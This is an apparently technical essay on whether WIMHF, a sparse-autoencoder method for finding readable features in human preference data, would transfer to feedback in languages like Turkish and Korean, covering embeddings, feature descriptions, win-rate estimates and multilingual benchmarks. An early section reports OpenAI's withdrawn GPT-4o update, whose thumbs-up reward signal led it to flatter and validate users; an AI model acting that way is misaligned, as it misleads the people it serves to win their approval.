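# Learned preference features in multilingual feedback data and culture-specific human preferences

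## Human feedback data and the question of other languages

Human feedback data are records of people's judgments about text written by language models. Chatbot developers use them to train models toward the replies people prefer. The most common record is the preference pair, which contains a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label showing which response a person chose, but not why. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) presented WIMHF, a method that searches such data for readable patterns behind the choices, for example that visitors to one website tend to pick responses with headings and lists. They tested it on seven datasets, all in English. It is an open question whether the method would work as well on feedback in Korean, Arabic or Turkish, and whether people who write in those languages would prefer the same things.

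### How developers collect and use preference pairs

A user might tell a chatbot that their father died last month and that they cannot get through a normal day, then ask what to do. One candidate response is spiritual and covers prayer, mourning rites and a bond that continues after death. The other is secular and suggests fixed hours for sleep, a bereavement group and a list of errands to hand to relatives. An annotator picks one of the two.

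*Llama 2* (2023) describes this routine for Meta's annotators, who wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. Meta drew the responses from two variants of its model to make them less alike. Companies also gather choices from the public. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors see responses from two models and vote for one. Some annotators mark how much better one response is on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B for training. Lambert also points out that the chosen response need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative shown.

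Movva and colleagues write the whole process as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Here p is the prompt, r_A and r_B are the two responses, and y is the label. The first factor depends on who writes the prompts, the second on which models answer them, and the third on who judges the responses. Moving from English to another language usually changes all three at once, so it is hard to tell where a difference came from. Published accounts are often little help. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions developers make about annotators, instructions and how to handle disagreement, and notes that technical reports often leave the reasons for these decisions partly or wholly unstated.

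In the classic procedure, the developer next trains a reward model, a model that predicts which response people prefer without explaining why. It gives each response a score s, and the standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then scores the chatbot's responses with the reward model and updates the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and updates the chatbot directly from the pairs. With either method, the chatbot can pick up any trait that regularly distinguishes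 chosen from rejected responses, even if the developer didn't intend it.

### Why developers want to know what the choices encode

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and such feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Most tests before launch had looked good.

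In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a limited and uneven preference for responses that validate the user across three datasets. They took the share of comparisons in which the chosen response validated the user more than the rejected one, and subtracted the share in which it validated the user less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which has annotators in five countries). When a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Arena voters favored the more validating response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favored the less validating one by 2.3. The datasets differed in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as their annotators, so these gaps may not reflect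 differences between the annotators. The same doubt would apply to a gap between an English dataset and a Japanese one.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, stress that each pair records a decision but not the rationale. An annotator who picks the secular response for the grieving user may have been put off by the other response's religious content, its lack of practical help, a tone that seemed to lecture, or its length. Telling these reasons apart requires a large number of pairs in which the differences do not always occur together.

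Developers have a practical reason to ask about languages other than English. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people, across every culture, who were then using ChatGPT each week. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a feedback dataset by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, covers 13 natural languages and draws on annotators from more than 80 countries. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues found that a modest amount of feedback from native speakers improved models' cultural awareness more than a larger amount of generic preference data did. It would be useful to know what, if anything, native speakers' judgments contain that generic ones lack.

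### From a pair of responses to a named feature

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. WIMHF uses an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text. Subtracting the embedding of response B from the embedding of response A gives the embedding difference. It holds information about how the two responses differ, but nobody can read that information directly from the numbers.

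A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of a few features from a learned list. In WIMHF the list has 32 features, and an average pair uses four of them. Each feature's value has a sign, so for the grieving user, a feature for spiritual content would be positive if response A is the spiritual one and negative if response B is.

A language model then reads a few pairs with large values of a feature and writes a feature description, a short account of what the feature responds to. An LLM judge, a language model that labels texts on request, reads other pairs and picks the response that shows the described feature more. The description's fidelity is the correlation between the judge's labels and the feature's values. The labels depend partly on which model is the judge. When Clifford and colleagues had different models apply the same written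 principle to the same pairs, the models agreed on which response it favored 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% within a single model.

A dataset's measurable preferences are the features on which its responses differ. If every response to every grieving user were secular, for example, no number of annotators could show whether people want spiritual ones. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose. Its size is the win-rate change, which is how much the feature shifts the predicted chance that a response is chosen, with length held constant. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that the feature "offers cultural/spiritual reflections rather than concrete practical details" has a win-rate change of −25 percentage points. The description contrasts both spiritual with worldly and reflective with practical, so the win-rate change doesn't show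 whether annotators disliked spiritual content or reflection in place of practical detail.

### What the WIMHF authors expect of other languages

Movva and colleagues removed non-English prompts before their analysis. They discuss this omission in a paragraph headed "Multilingual data" in Appendix E of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper. They applied the same filter in their October 2025 preprint, but its appendices don't include that paragraph.

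The authors "expect WIMHF to generalize to multilingual data", provided that the embedding models and the language models used for interpretation "perform well in the target languages". They say they left out other languages to allow "more direct qualitative validation by the authors and expert annotators". They concede that "some preferences may be language- or culture-specific", and name multilingual feedback as an important direction for future work.

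"Generalize" can mean that someone could run the whole WIMHF procedure, which trains a new SAE for every dataset, on Korean pairs and get sensible features of Korean data. It can also mean, more ambitiously, that a feature learned from English data would mean the same thing in Korean and matter to the same degree. The wording fits the first reading better, and the concession suggests that the authors do not hold the second. But comparing languages, or applying English findings to a chatbot with users everywhere, requires the second to be true.

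The modest reading has a loose precedent. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) applied a similar method, using an SAE on multilingual embeddings and descriptions written by a language model, to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The features in that study had to predict whether the final answer was correct. Researchers can check this against a known answer, but they have no such reference for whether a grieving person ought to prefer the spiritual response.

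### Four claims inside the word "transfer"

To say that a preference feature transfers from English to another language is to make four separate claims.

1. The embedding represents the same difference. When two responses in the new language differ as the English ones did, the feature takes a clear value with the same sign.
2. The description still fits. It says what the feature responds to in the new language, so an LLM judge's labels follow the feature's values there too.
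3. The feature affects choices in the same way. Its win-rate change has the same direction and roughly the same size.
4. People who know the language and the culture confirm it. They recognize the described difference in the pairs and agree that it is what annotators were responding to.

The condition about well-performing models applies to the first two claims, and the concession about language- and culture-specific preferences applies to the third. The authors kept to English so that they could make checks like the fourth. Even flawless embedding models and judges would therefore leave the third and fourth claims open.

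If someone collected pairs like the grieving user's in Turkish, a weak embedding model might capture only that both responses are about death. The feature would then stay near zero, leaving nothing to describe.

With a better embedding model, the feature that separates spiritual from secular responses in English may also separate them in Turkish. Its largest values could still come from pairs in which one response contains *Allah rahmet eylesin* ("may God have mercy on him"), a stock condolence that people also use out of courtesy, but is otherwise as practical as the other. A judge that reads Turkish well would label neither response as offering spiritual reflections. Fidelity would fall, and the English description would no longer fit, even though the embedding had worked as intended. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) calls the reliability of machine-written feature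 labels in general an open concern.

Alternatively, the description may be accurate, with large values marking responses that have spiritual content, but Turkish annotators may choose those responses more often than secular ones. The third claim would then be false even though the method worked. WIMHF would have found a difference in what annotators chose, and researchers would still need to find out whether it came from culture or from the prompts and instructions.

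The last case is the hardest to notice. Suppose the win-rate change in Turkish is −25 points, exactly as in English. Turkish readers reading the pairs might see that the spiritual responses address the mourner with the familiar *sen* and the practical ones with the polite *siz*. The annotators may have been rejecting the familiar form of address rather than the spiritual content. If so, the explanation would be wrong even though the description fits the texts and the number matches the English result. Modern English has no such pair of pronouns, so a list of features learned from English would not include this difference.

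A matching win-rate change is also weak evidence for the earlier claims. The calculation uses the feature's values but not its description, so a researcher can get the same win-rate change in two languages even if the description fits only one of them.

Native speakers' choices alone do not establish the fourth claim either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority judgment of harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Asking annotators for their reasons helps only to a degree because, as Movva and colleagues note, people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately. For example, a Turkish annotator who disliked a response for its use of *sen* might well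 report that it was too religious.

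## How preference features are learned and tested in English

WIMHF learns features from a dataset, describes them, and then estimates how well they predict choices. Movva and colleagues ran it on seven datasets, including Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF. The other four were PRISM, in which people from many countries rated responses from 21 models; a collection of Reddit comments, with upvotes in place of annotators' choices; PKU-SafeRLHF, which centers on harmful requests; and the mixture of preference pairs used to train a model called Tulu 3.

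Before learning any features, the researchers removed non-English prompts, using a dataset's own language labels where it had them and otherwise fastText, a program that identifies the language of a text. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to remove prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as math problems, because correctness may dominate those choices and embeddings are unlikely to encode it. Repeating the study in Turkish would require both filters to work in Turkish. Finally, the researchers swapped responses A and B at random so that a habit of picking the first response would not be mistaken for a preference.

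### From an embedding difference to 32 features

In the first step, WIMHF embeds each response without its prompt, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and takes the embedding difference:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

The SAE multiplies e_Δ by a table of learned weights to get 32 values, one per feature. It sets most of them to zero and tries to rebuild e_Δ from the rest, and training adjusts the weights until the rebuilt difference is as close to the original as possible. In a batch of 100 pairs, the SAE keeps only the 400 largest values, so a pair has four non-zero features on average but may have two or seven. The name for this rule is BatchTopK. The SAE also has a "Matryoshka" design, after the nested dolls. Its training error is the sum of two parts,

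L = L₈ + L₃₂

where L₈ is the error when the SAE rebuilds the difference from the first eight features alone, and L₃₂ is the error with all 32. This encourages a mix of broad and fine features.

Most SAEs don't allow negative values. Under that restriction, a zero for spirituality could mean either that neither response is spiritual or that response B is. Movva and colleagues allowed negative values because they found that SAEs without them use two features for one concept, one for each direction.

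For the grieving user, let A be the spiritual response and B the secular one. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that an embedding had three numbers instead of 1,536:

e_A = (0.40, −0.10, 0.25)
e_B = (0.10, 0.20, 0.25)
e_Δ = (0.30, −0.30, 0)

The third number might reflect that both responses are about death, and it cancels out. If the weights for the spiritual feature are (2, −2, 1), its value is 2 × 0.30 + (−2) × (−0.30) + 1 × 0 = 1.2. Swapping the responses would make it −1.2. To rebuild the difference, the SAE multiplies 1.2 by the direction it has learned for this feature, (0.25, −0.25, 0), and gets (0.30, −0.30, 0). With real embeddings, about three other features would contribute and the match would be approximate.

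Thirty-two features is very few for an SAE. Movva and colleagues tried up to 128 and found that this didn't predict choices any better, although on Community Alignment the larger set contained 72 distinct, well-described features instead of 24. They advise that more varied datasets may need more features, which probably applies to a dataset that mixes languages.

Because each dataset gets its own SAE, feature 7 in one list is unrelated to feature 7 in another. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, and used an existing SAE to identify which of 65,536 features were active in each text. Because the list of features is fixed, researchers can count the same feature in any two datasets. That would make English and Korean data easier to compare, as long as the feature responds to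 the same thing in both languages.

### Describing a feature and scoring the description

In the second step, GPT-5 writes five candidate descriptions of each feature, each from a different set of five pairs in the top 5% of the feature's values. GPT-5 mini then judges each candidate on 300 other pairs where the feature is non-zero, answering +1 if response A shows the described property more, −1 if response B does, and 0 if neither does. WIMHF computes fidelity from these answers as a Pearson correlation and keeps the candidate with the highest score.

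With 32 features to test, a few descriptions could pass by chance. Movva and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.0016. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. A description that passes is therefore related to the feature but may still miss most of what the feature responds to. The mean fidelity was 0.33. The researchers treat descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs across the range of a feature's values.

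Across the seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features had significant descriptions, and 18.0 were also distinct from one another. The researchers got fewer significant descriptions when they replaced the SAE with simpler methods and left everything else the same. Using the 32 embedding numbers that vary most gave 12.7, and principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique that looks for the directions in which data vary most, gave 4.9. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used the same SAE design to study the choices of three language models instead of people. They also removed non-English conversations, and got 18 significant descriptions from the SAE and 4 from PCA.

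This step uses English for the instructions to both models, the pairs they read and the descriptions that pass between them. A Turkish version could move everything into Turkish, or it could keep the descriptions in English and have the judge compare an English phrase with Turkish texts. Movva and colleagues note that high fidelity requires an interpretable feature, a good description and a reliable judge, so a low fidelity score in Turkish would not show which of these was missing.

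### Estimating what annotators preferred

The third step brings in the annotators' choices for the first time. For each feature, WIMHF fits a logistic regression, which has the same form as the reward model's formula:

Pr(annotator chose A) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the number of words in A minus the number in B. Both are in standard deviations, so z = 1 means one standard deviation above the feature's average. The fit supplies α, β and γ. A rise of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds that the annotator chose A by e^β. (The paper has "log-odds" at this point, which is a slip.)

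In Community Alignment, the feature that contrasts spiritual reflections with practical details has β = −0.26, so each standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 0.77. Suppose that the value of 1.2 for the grieving user's pair amounts to 1.9 standard deviations and that the two responses are equally long. Since the order of the responses is random, α is close to zero, and

Pr(annotator chose A) = σ(−0.26 × 1.9) = σ(−0.49) ≈ 0.38

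If the spiritual response were B instead, z would be −1.9 and the probability about 0.62. Moving the spiritual content from B to A lowers response A's probability by about 24 percentage points.

The win-rate change measures this gap directly. WIMHF drops the pairs on which the feature is zero, replaces z with a marker D that is 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones, and fits the regression again. It then averages the difference between the two predictions over all remaining pairs:

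win-rate change = average of [σ(α + β + γ·ℓ) − σ(α + γ·ℓ)]

The worked example comes close to the published −25 points because 1.9 standard deviations is a typical non-zero value for the spiritual feature. The feature is non-zero in 27% of pairs, so if its non-zero values are all about the same size, that size is 1 / √0.27 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations.

Movva and colleagues control for length because people often favor longer responses, and without the control, features that correlate with length show up as preferences. Counting words works well in English. In Turkish, the single word *evlerinizden* means "from your houses", but measuring ℓ in standard deviations within Turkish removes most of the difference in scale. Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces might count a whole sentence as one word. In Chinese, this would leave length almost uncontrolled,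 and the effect of length could be wrongly attributed to a feature for long, structured responses.

In Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 features with significant descriptions predicted choices, compared with 7 of 22 in Arena. Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets, and having more pairs makes weaker effects detectable. A small Korean dataset would therefore tend to yield fewer expressed preferences than a large English one, even if Korean annotators had just as many preferences.

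The regression finds correlations, so a feature can predict choices without causing them. Responses in Community Alignment that emphasize environmental sustainability lose 34 points, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so the annotators were probably rejecting a digression. For example, one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Because WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompts, it cannot directly distinguish relevant environmental advice from irrelevant advice.

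*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a top-down method to narrow down what drives a choice. A language model lists reasons why someone might choose either option and condenses them into a few dimensions. The method then looks for matching directions in the embeddings. This keeps the focus on differences that people could plausibly care about. For chatbot responses, however, 15 such dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, movies and wines. The dimensions also depend on which reasons the language model lists. If these are mainly reasons common among English speakers, they could leave out a Turkish reader's objection to *sen*, which a bottom-up method could still find if the embeddings capture the difference.

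### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues tested their features in three ways. First, they predicted annotators' choices from all 32 features together and measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the annotator chose A than to a random pair in which the annotator chose B. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. For comparison, they trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and ran a regression on the full embedding difference. On average over five datasets, the features reached an AUC of 0.672 and the reward model reached 0.766.

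| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The 93% on Arena is high partly because the reward model does poorly there. In absolute terms, the features predict choices better on Reddit than on Arena.

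On HH-RLHF, the features fall 0.202 short of the reward model. The regression on the full embedding difference already falls 0.142 short, and the SAE adds only 0.060, so having only 32 features is not the main problem. Either the embeddings lack information that the reward model gets from the text, or they contain it and a simple regression on their difference fails to use it. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt's embedding with the response's, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

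The results of Wedgwood and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings of prompts and responses, and it predicted the language models' choices with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the SAE features. The network and the final test each used their own 80/20 split of the data. If the splits differed, the network was trained on most of the test pairs, so its scores may be too high. Although the network predicted choices more accurately, at most 6 of the 32 features drawn from it had a significant description.

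Two other projects try to make the preference predictor interpretable. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to find preference-related directions inside a language model and trained a small scoring component on them. The resulting reward model outperformed most mainstream reward models with less than 1% of the trainable parameters. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes a reward model with an SAE built into it. Both approaches explain how a model scores responses, so they explain annotators' choices only indirectly.

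A low AUC in a new language would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the embedding model handles the language badly, that the regression is too simple, or that the annotators disagree. Training a reward model on the same pairs would help narrow down the cause, as it does for HH-RLHF, but only if the underlying language model performs well in that language.

### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

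In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the procedure. They start from people's choices and look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

agreement(original choices, choices of a language model that follows c)

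The Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) algorithm has five steps. A language model reads each pair of responses with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". An embedding model groups similar principles, and the algorithm keeps one at random from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to each pair, either voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. Finally, the algorithm discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or do not improve agreement with the labels, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

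To test whether the principles carry real information, Findeis and colleagues flipped every label in a set of human choices, so that the worse response counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the flipped labels without a constitution and with 61% when it followed a constitution derived from 324 flipped pairs. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo could not beat chance with constitutions that worked for GPT-4o, so the score, like fidelity, depends on the judging model.

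Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from each method on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of ICAI's. When both sets were included in one regression, 34 of WIMHF's features and 21 of ICAI's remained significant. ICAI missed that Arena's voters tended to favor unsafe responses over refusals and that they liked headings and lists. Counting significant features favors a method that finds many separate preferences over one that finds a few broad ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, ICAI had more features that remained significant in the joint regression, 8 to WIMHF's 4. Movva and colleagues conclude that the methods can complement each other.

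The two methods would also have different problems in other languages. ICAI uses embeddings only to group short principles, which can be in English whatever the language of the responses. A weak embedding model for Turkish would therefore do ICAI little harm, but ICAI relies more heavily on a language model to interpret individual Turkish pairs. Because that model sees the labels from the start, ICAI also does not identify measurable preferences that the annotators did not express.

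### Checks against annotators and researchers

For their second test, Movva and colleagues used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. WIMHF did not use these explanations as input. On 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 checked whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the four features active on that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% when it checked four random inactive features instead.

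The 27-point difference is good evidence that the features pick up things annotators notice. It is weaker evidence about what annotators like, because GPT-5 was told to ignore direction, so a feature described as "does not discuss AI" would match the explanation of an annotator who enjoyed the discussion of AI.

Annotators' explanations are also an imperfect guide to their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 PRISM participants who had rated responses and then stated their reasons. The reasons followed the participants' impressions of a response, such as how helpful it seemed, more closely than measurable properties of the text. For example, an annotator may praise a response as practical because its list format made it seem so. The feature for practical suggestions would then match the explanation even though the format had decided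 the choice. But participants who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings, so explanations that name something concrete deserve more trust than general praise.

In the third test, three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that had predicted choices in a separate regression on five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. A feature counted as interpretable if its meaning was clear and a reader could easily decide whether a response had it, and as helpful if the rater would explore it further to understand what people prefer. Neither rating measures whether the description fits the pairs it came from, and the authors describe the exercise as a basic "sniff test". In a Korean study, a researcher who knows no Korean could rate the description "uses informal language" as perfectly clear without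 knowing whether the feature responds to informality, missing honorifics or spelling mistakes.

### A second embedding model on one English dataset

Expecting WIMHF to work in other languages assumes that it does not depend on a particular embedding model. Movva and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by repeating the procedure with ModernBERT-embed, a freely available model. They matched each original feature to the new feature with the most similar description and concluded that any strong embedding model should give similar features. They also ran this comparison on HH-RLHF between two SAEs that differed only in their random starting point.

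The support for this conclusion is thin. Every feature has a nearest neighbor, so matching always produces pairs, and the paper shows five examples for each comparison instead of a score for how many features recur. Most of the examples read like paraphrases, but one pairs a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with a feature about brief responses that lack detail, and the second feature does not mention harm. Many of HH-RLHF's features concern refusals, evasions and clarifying questions, which makes similar descriptions easy to find. The features also predict choices least well on this dataset. Most importantly, both embedding models were given English text, and two models that agree on English could still differ widely in how well they represent Turkish or Korean.

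## Whether text embeddings capture the same differences in every language

A feature learned from English can work in Turkish only if the embedding model turns the same contrast into roughly the same numbers in both languages. The best multilingual models do this fairly well for differences in meaning, though less well in languages with little written text. There is much less evidence on whether they do it for differences in tone and politeness.

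### What subtraction removes

A simple model splits the embedding of response r in language L into three parts:

e(r, L) = m(r) + o(L) + i(r, L)

The meaning m(r) is the same in every language, and the language offset o(L) is the same for every text in a language. The interaction i(r, L) is the remainder, which depends on both the text and the language. One can split any embedding into these three parts, so the useful question is how large the interaction is.

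Subtracting two responses in the same language gives

e_Δ = [m(A) − m(B)] + [i(A, L) − i(B, L)]

The offset has canceled and the interaction has not. In the three-number example for the grieving user, the English embeddings were (0.40, −0.10, 0.25) for the spiritual response and (0.10, 0.20, 0.25) for the secular one, and the spiritual feature had a value of 1.2. Suppose that Turkish adds an offset of (0.05, 0.10, 0.40) to every text and that there is no interaction:

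e_A = (0.45, 0.00, 0.65)
e_B = (0.15, 0.30, 0.65)
e_Δ = (0.30, −0.30, 0)

The difference is the same as in English, so the feature's value is also 1.2. Suppose instead that the model captures religious content less well in Turkish, which adds an interaction of (−0.20, 0.20, 0) to the spiritual response. The difference shrinks to (0.10, −0.10, 0) and the value to 0.4. After training, WIMHF's SAE sets values below a learned threshold to zero, so the feature could go undetected in this pair.

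The interaction also contains useful information. Two Turkish responses that differ only in addressing the mourner as *sen* or *siz* have the same English translation, so in this model they have the same meaning, and the whole difference between them is interaction. An embedding model with no interaction would be ideal for transferring English features but would miss this distinction.

If one response is in Turkish and the other in English, the offset doesn't cancel. With no interaction, the Turkish spiritual response minus the English secular one is (0.35, −0.20, 0.40), and the spiritual feature rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Even when both responses are secular, the difference is (0.05, 0.10, 0.40) and the spiritual feature is 0.3. Because the offset is the same in every such pair, an SAE can reduce its error by using a feature to represent it, and a language model might describe that feature as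 "answers in Turkish rather than English". People who write to a chatbot in Turkish would probably choose the Turkish answer, so the feature could have a large win-rate change even though it measures little about their other preferences.

Such pairs do occur. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) discusses "language confusion", in which a model writes fluent text in a language the user didn't want. Researchers could measure how often annotators reject these responses, then remove the mixed pairs before training the SAE.

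Some evidence suggests that a constant offset between languages is a reasonable approximation. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), earlier work on XLM-R, a language model that underlies several multilingual embedding models, found that languages occupy roughly parallel regions separated by fixed vectors. Qian and Scherrer found something similar in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, during translation. Adding one fixed vector to its internal state pushed the output toward English about as well as copying in the state from a successful English translation of the same content (gains of 29.4 and 28.5 points, respectively, on a translation score). But no set of SAE features reproduced the effect, so an SAE may not isolate language as neatly as the example suggests. Both findings concern the internal states of language models, and finished text embeddings may behave differently.

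### What "performs well" means on embedding benchmarks

Movva and colleagues expect WIMHF to work where embedding models perform well. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the usual benchmark for these models, with tasks covering more than 250 languages. In retrieval tasks, a model must place a query near the documents that answer it. In bitext mining, it must match sentences with their translations. Other tasks include classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are.

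The best public model in the study, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, averaged 63.2 on the main multilingual benchmark of 132 tasks, while an English model, all-mpnet-base, averaged 42.5. On a separate benchmark for languages of India, they averaged 70.2 and 33.6. Training data mattered more than size. In languages with fewer than 300 million speakers, the e5 model, which builds on XLM-R, did markedly better than much larger models built on Mistral 7B, which were trained mostly on English.

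*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) found that 798 of the 1,037 languages in a later version of the benchmark had only one dataset, which leaves little to average. In the five languages studied closely, the most dependable model varied by task. For example, it was bge-m3 for bitext mining and Qwen3-Embedding-8B for classification.

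Regional benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *SEA-BED* (Ponwitayarat et al.) tested 17 embedding models on Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION-Embedding* (2026) reports that a new regional model averaged 0.800 on that benchmark, compared with 0.789 for multilingual-e5-large-instruct. A smaller version of the regional model outperformed a competing model by especially large margins in Lao and Khmer, so a regional model may be worth trying for feedback in those languages.

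The embedding model WIMHF uses, text-embedding-3-small, is harder to assess. OpenAI released it in January 2024 (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). It averages 44.0 on MIRACL, a retrieval benchmark with 18 languages, up from 31.4 for its predecessor (Dataconomy, 2024). Pinecone, a database company, lists 54.9 for the larger model, text-embedding-3-large. The two models are much closer on an English benchmark, at 62.3 and 64.6. Switching to the larger model might therefore matter more for Turkish than for English. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page describes it as the company's most capable model for non-English tasks.

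These figures are averages over languages. *Efficient fine-tuning methodology of text embedding models for information retrieval* (2024) repeats the 54.9 in a table but has a dash for every individual language. An average of 44.0 could come from a strong score in Korean and a weak one in Swahili, or the reverse. Anyone planning to run WIMHF in a particular language would have to test the model in that language first.

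### Finer differences in meaning

Retrieval tests mostly measure whether a model matches texts by topic. The two responses in a preference pair usually share a topic, so a harder test is more relevant. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) provides one for more than 275 languages. Each test item pairs an English sentence, such as "The doctor believes the treatment works", with a version whose meaning is slightly altered, such as "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". A model passes if it places a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Other alterations swap who did what to whom, or replace a word with its opposite or a more general term, such as "penguin" with "bird".

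If similarity is the dot product of embeddings scaled to length 1, the model passes when

(e_original − e_altered) · e_translation > 0

The expression in brackets is an embedding difference, as in WIMHF. The test therefore checks whether a difference between two English texts aligns with a text in another language, as it must for an English feature to transfer.

LaBSE, a model trained to match translations, had an average accuracy of 0.879 over three datasets, where guessing would give 0.5. This was the second-best result, but LaBSE had come eighth of twelve on MMTEB's multilingual benchmark, so a high rank on general tasks is a poor guide to this ability. Similarly, *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) ranks Google's model of that name third among models with under a billion parameters on a multilingual leaderboard, but it came seventh of the 14 models that Michail and colleagues compared on Romansh,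 a small Swiss language.

Accuracy falls in Romansh, a language with very little text. Rumantsch Grischun is a standardized written form, while Sursilvan (about 18,000 speakers) and Sutsilvan (about 1,000) are traditional varieties.

| Model | Average over 61 languages | Rumantsch Grischun | Sursilvan | Sutsilvan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.768 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 0.819 | 0.773 | 0.746 | 0.723 |
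| granite-embedding-107m | 0.759 | 0.733 | 0.715 | 0.684 |

Accuracy was higher for languages with more text in a common training collection (rank correlation of 0.77 on one dataset). Turkish and Korean have far more text online than Romansh, so the worst of these results probably don't apply to them.

Length is a more general concern. On one dataset, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, and chatbot responses often run to several paragraphs. This drop may overstate the problem for WIMHF, because Michail and colleagues changed only one sentence in each paragraph, whereas two chatbot responses usually differ throughout.

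### Tone and politeness

In English, text-embedding-3-small captures some differences in tone. Movva and colleagues found a feature for informal language or slang in the Reddit data and one for a neutral, formal tone in PRISM. English writers often signal formality through word choice, which also affects what a text seems to be about, while Korean writers can signal it by changing only the verb endings.

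Benchmarks rarely reward models for representing such endings. A search for funeral customs should return the same pages however politely the user phrases it. In bitext mining, "Did you sleep?" matches both the familiar *Uyudun mu?* and the polite *Uyudunuz mu?*. Training a model to match translations therefore pushes it to give all three sentences nearly the same embedding. This may make LaBSE good at matching meaning across languages but poor at separating *sen* from *siz*. Michail and colleagues' test can't settle this because they make every alteration in English, which limits the test to distinctions that English expresses.

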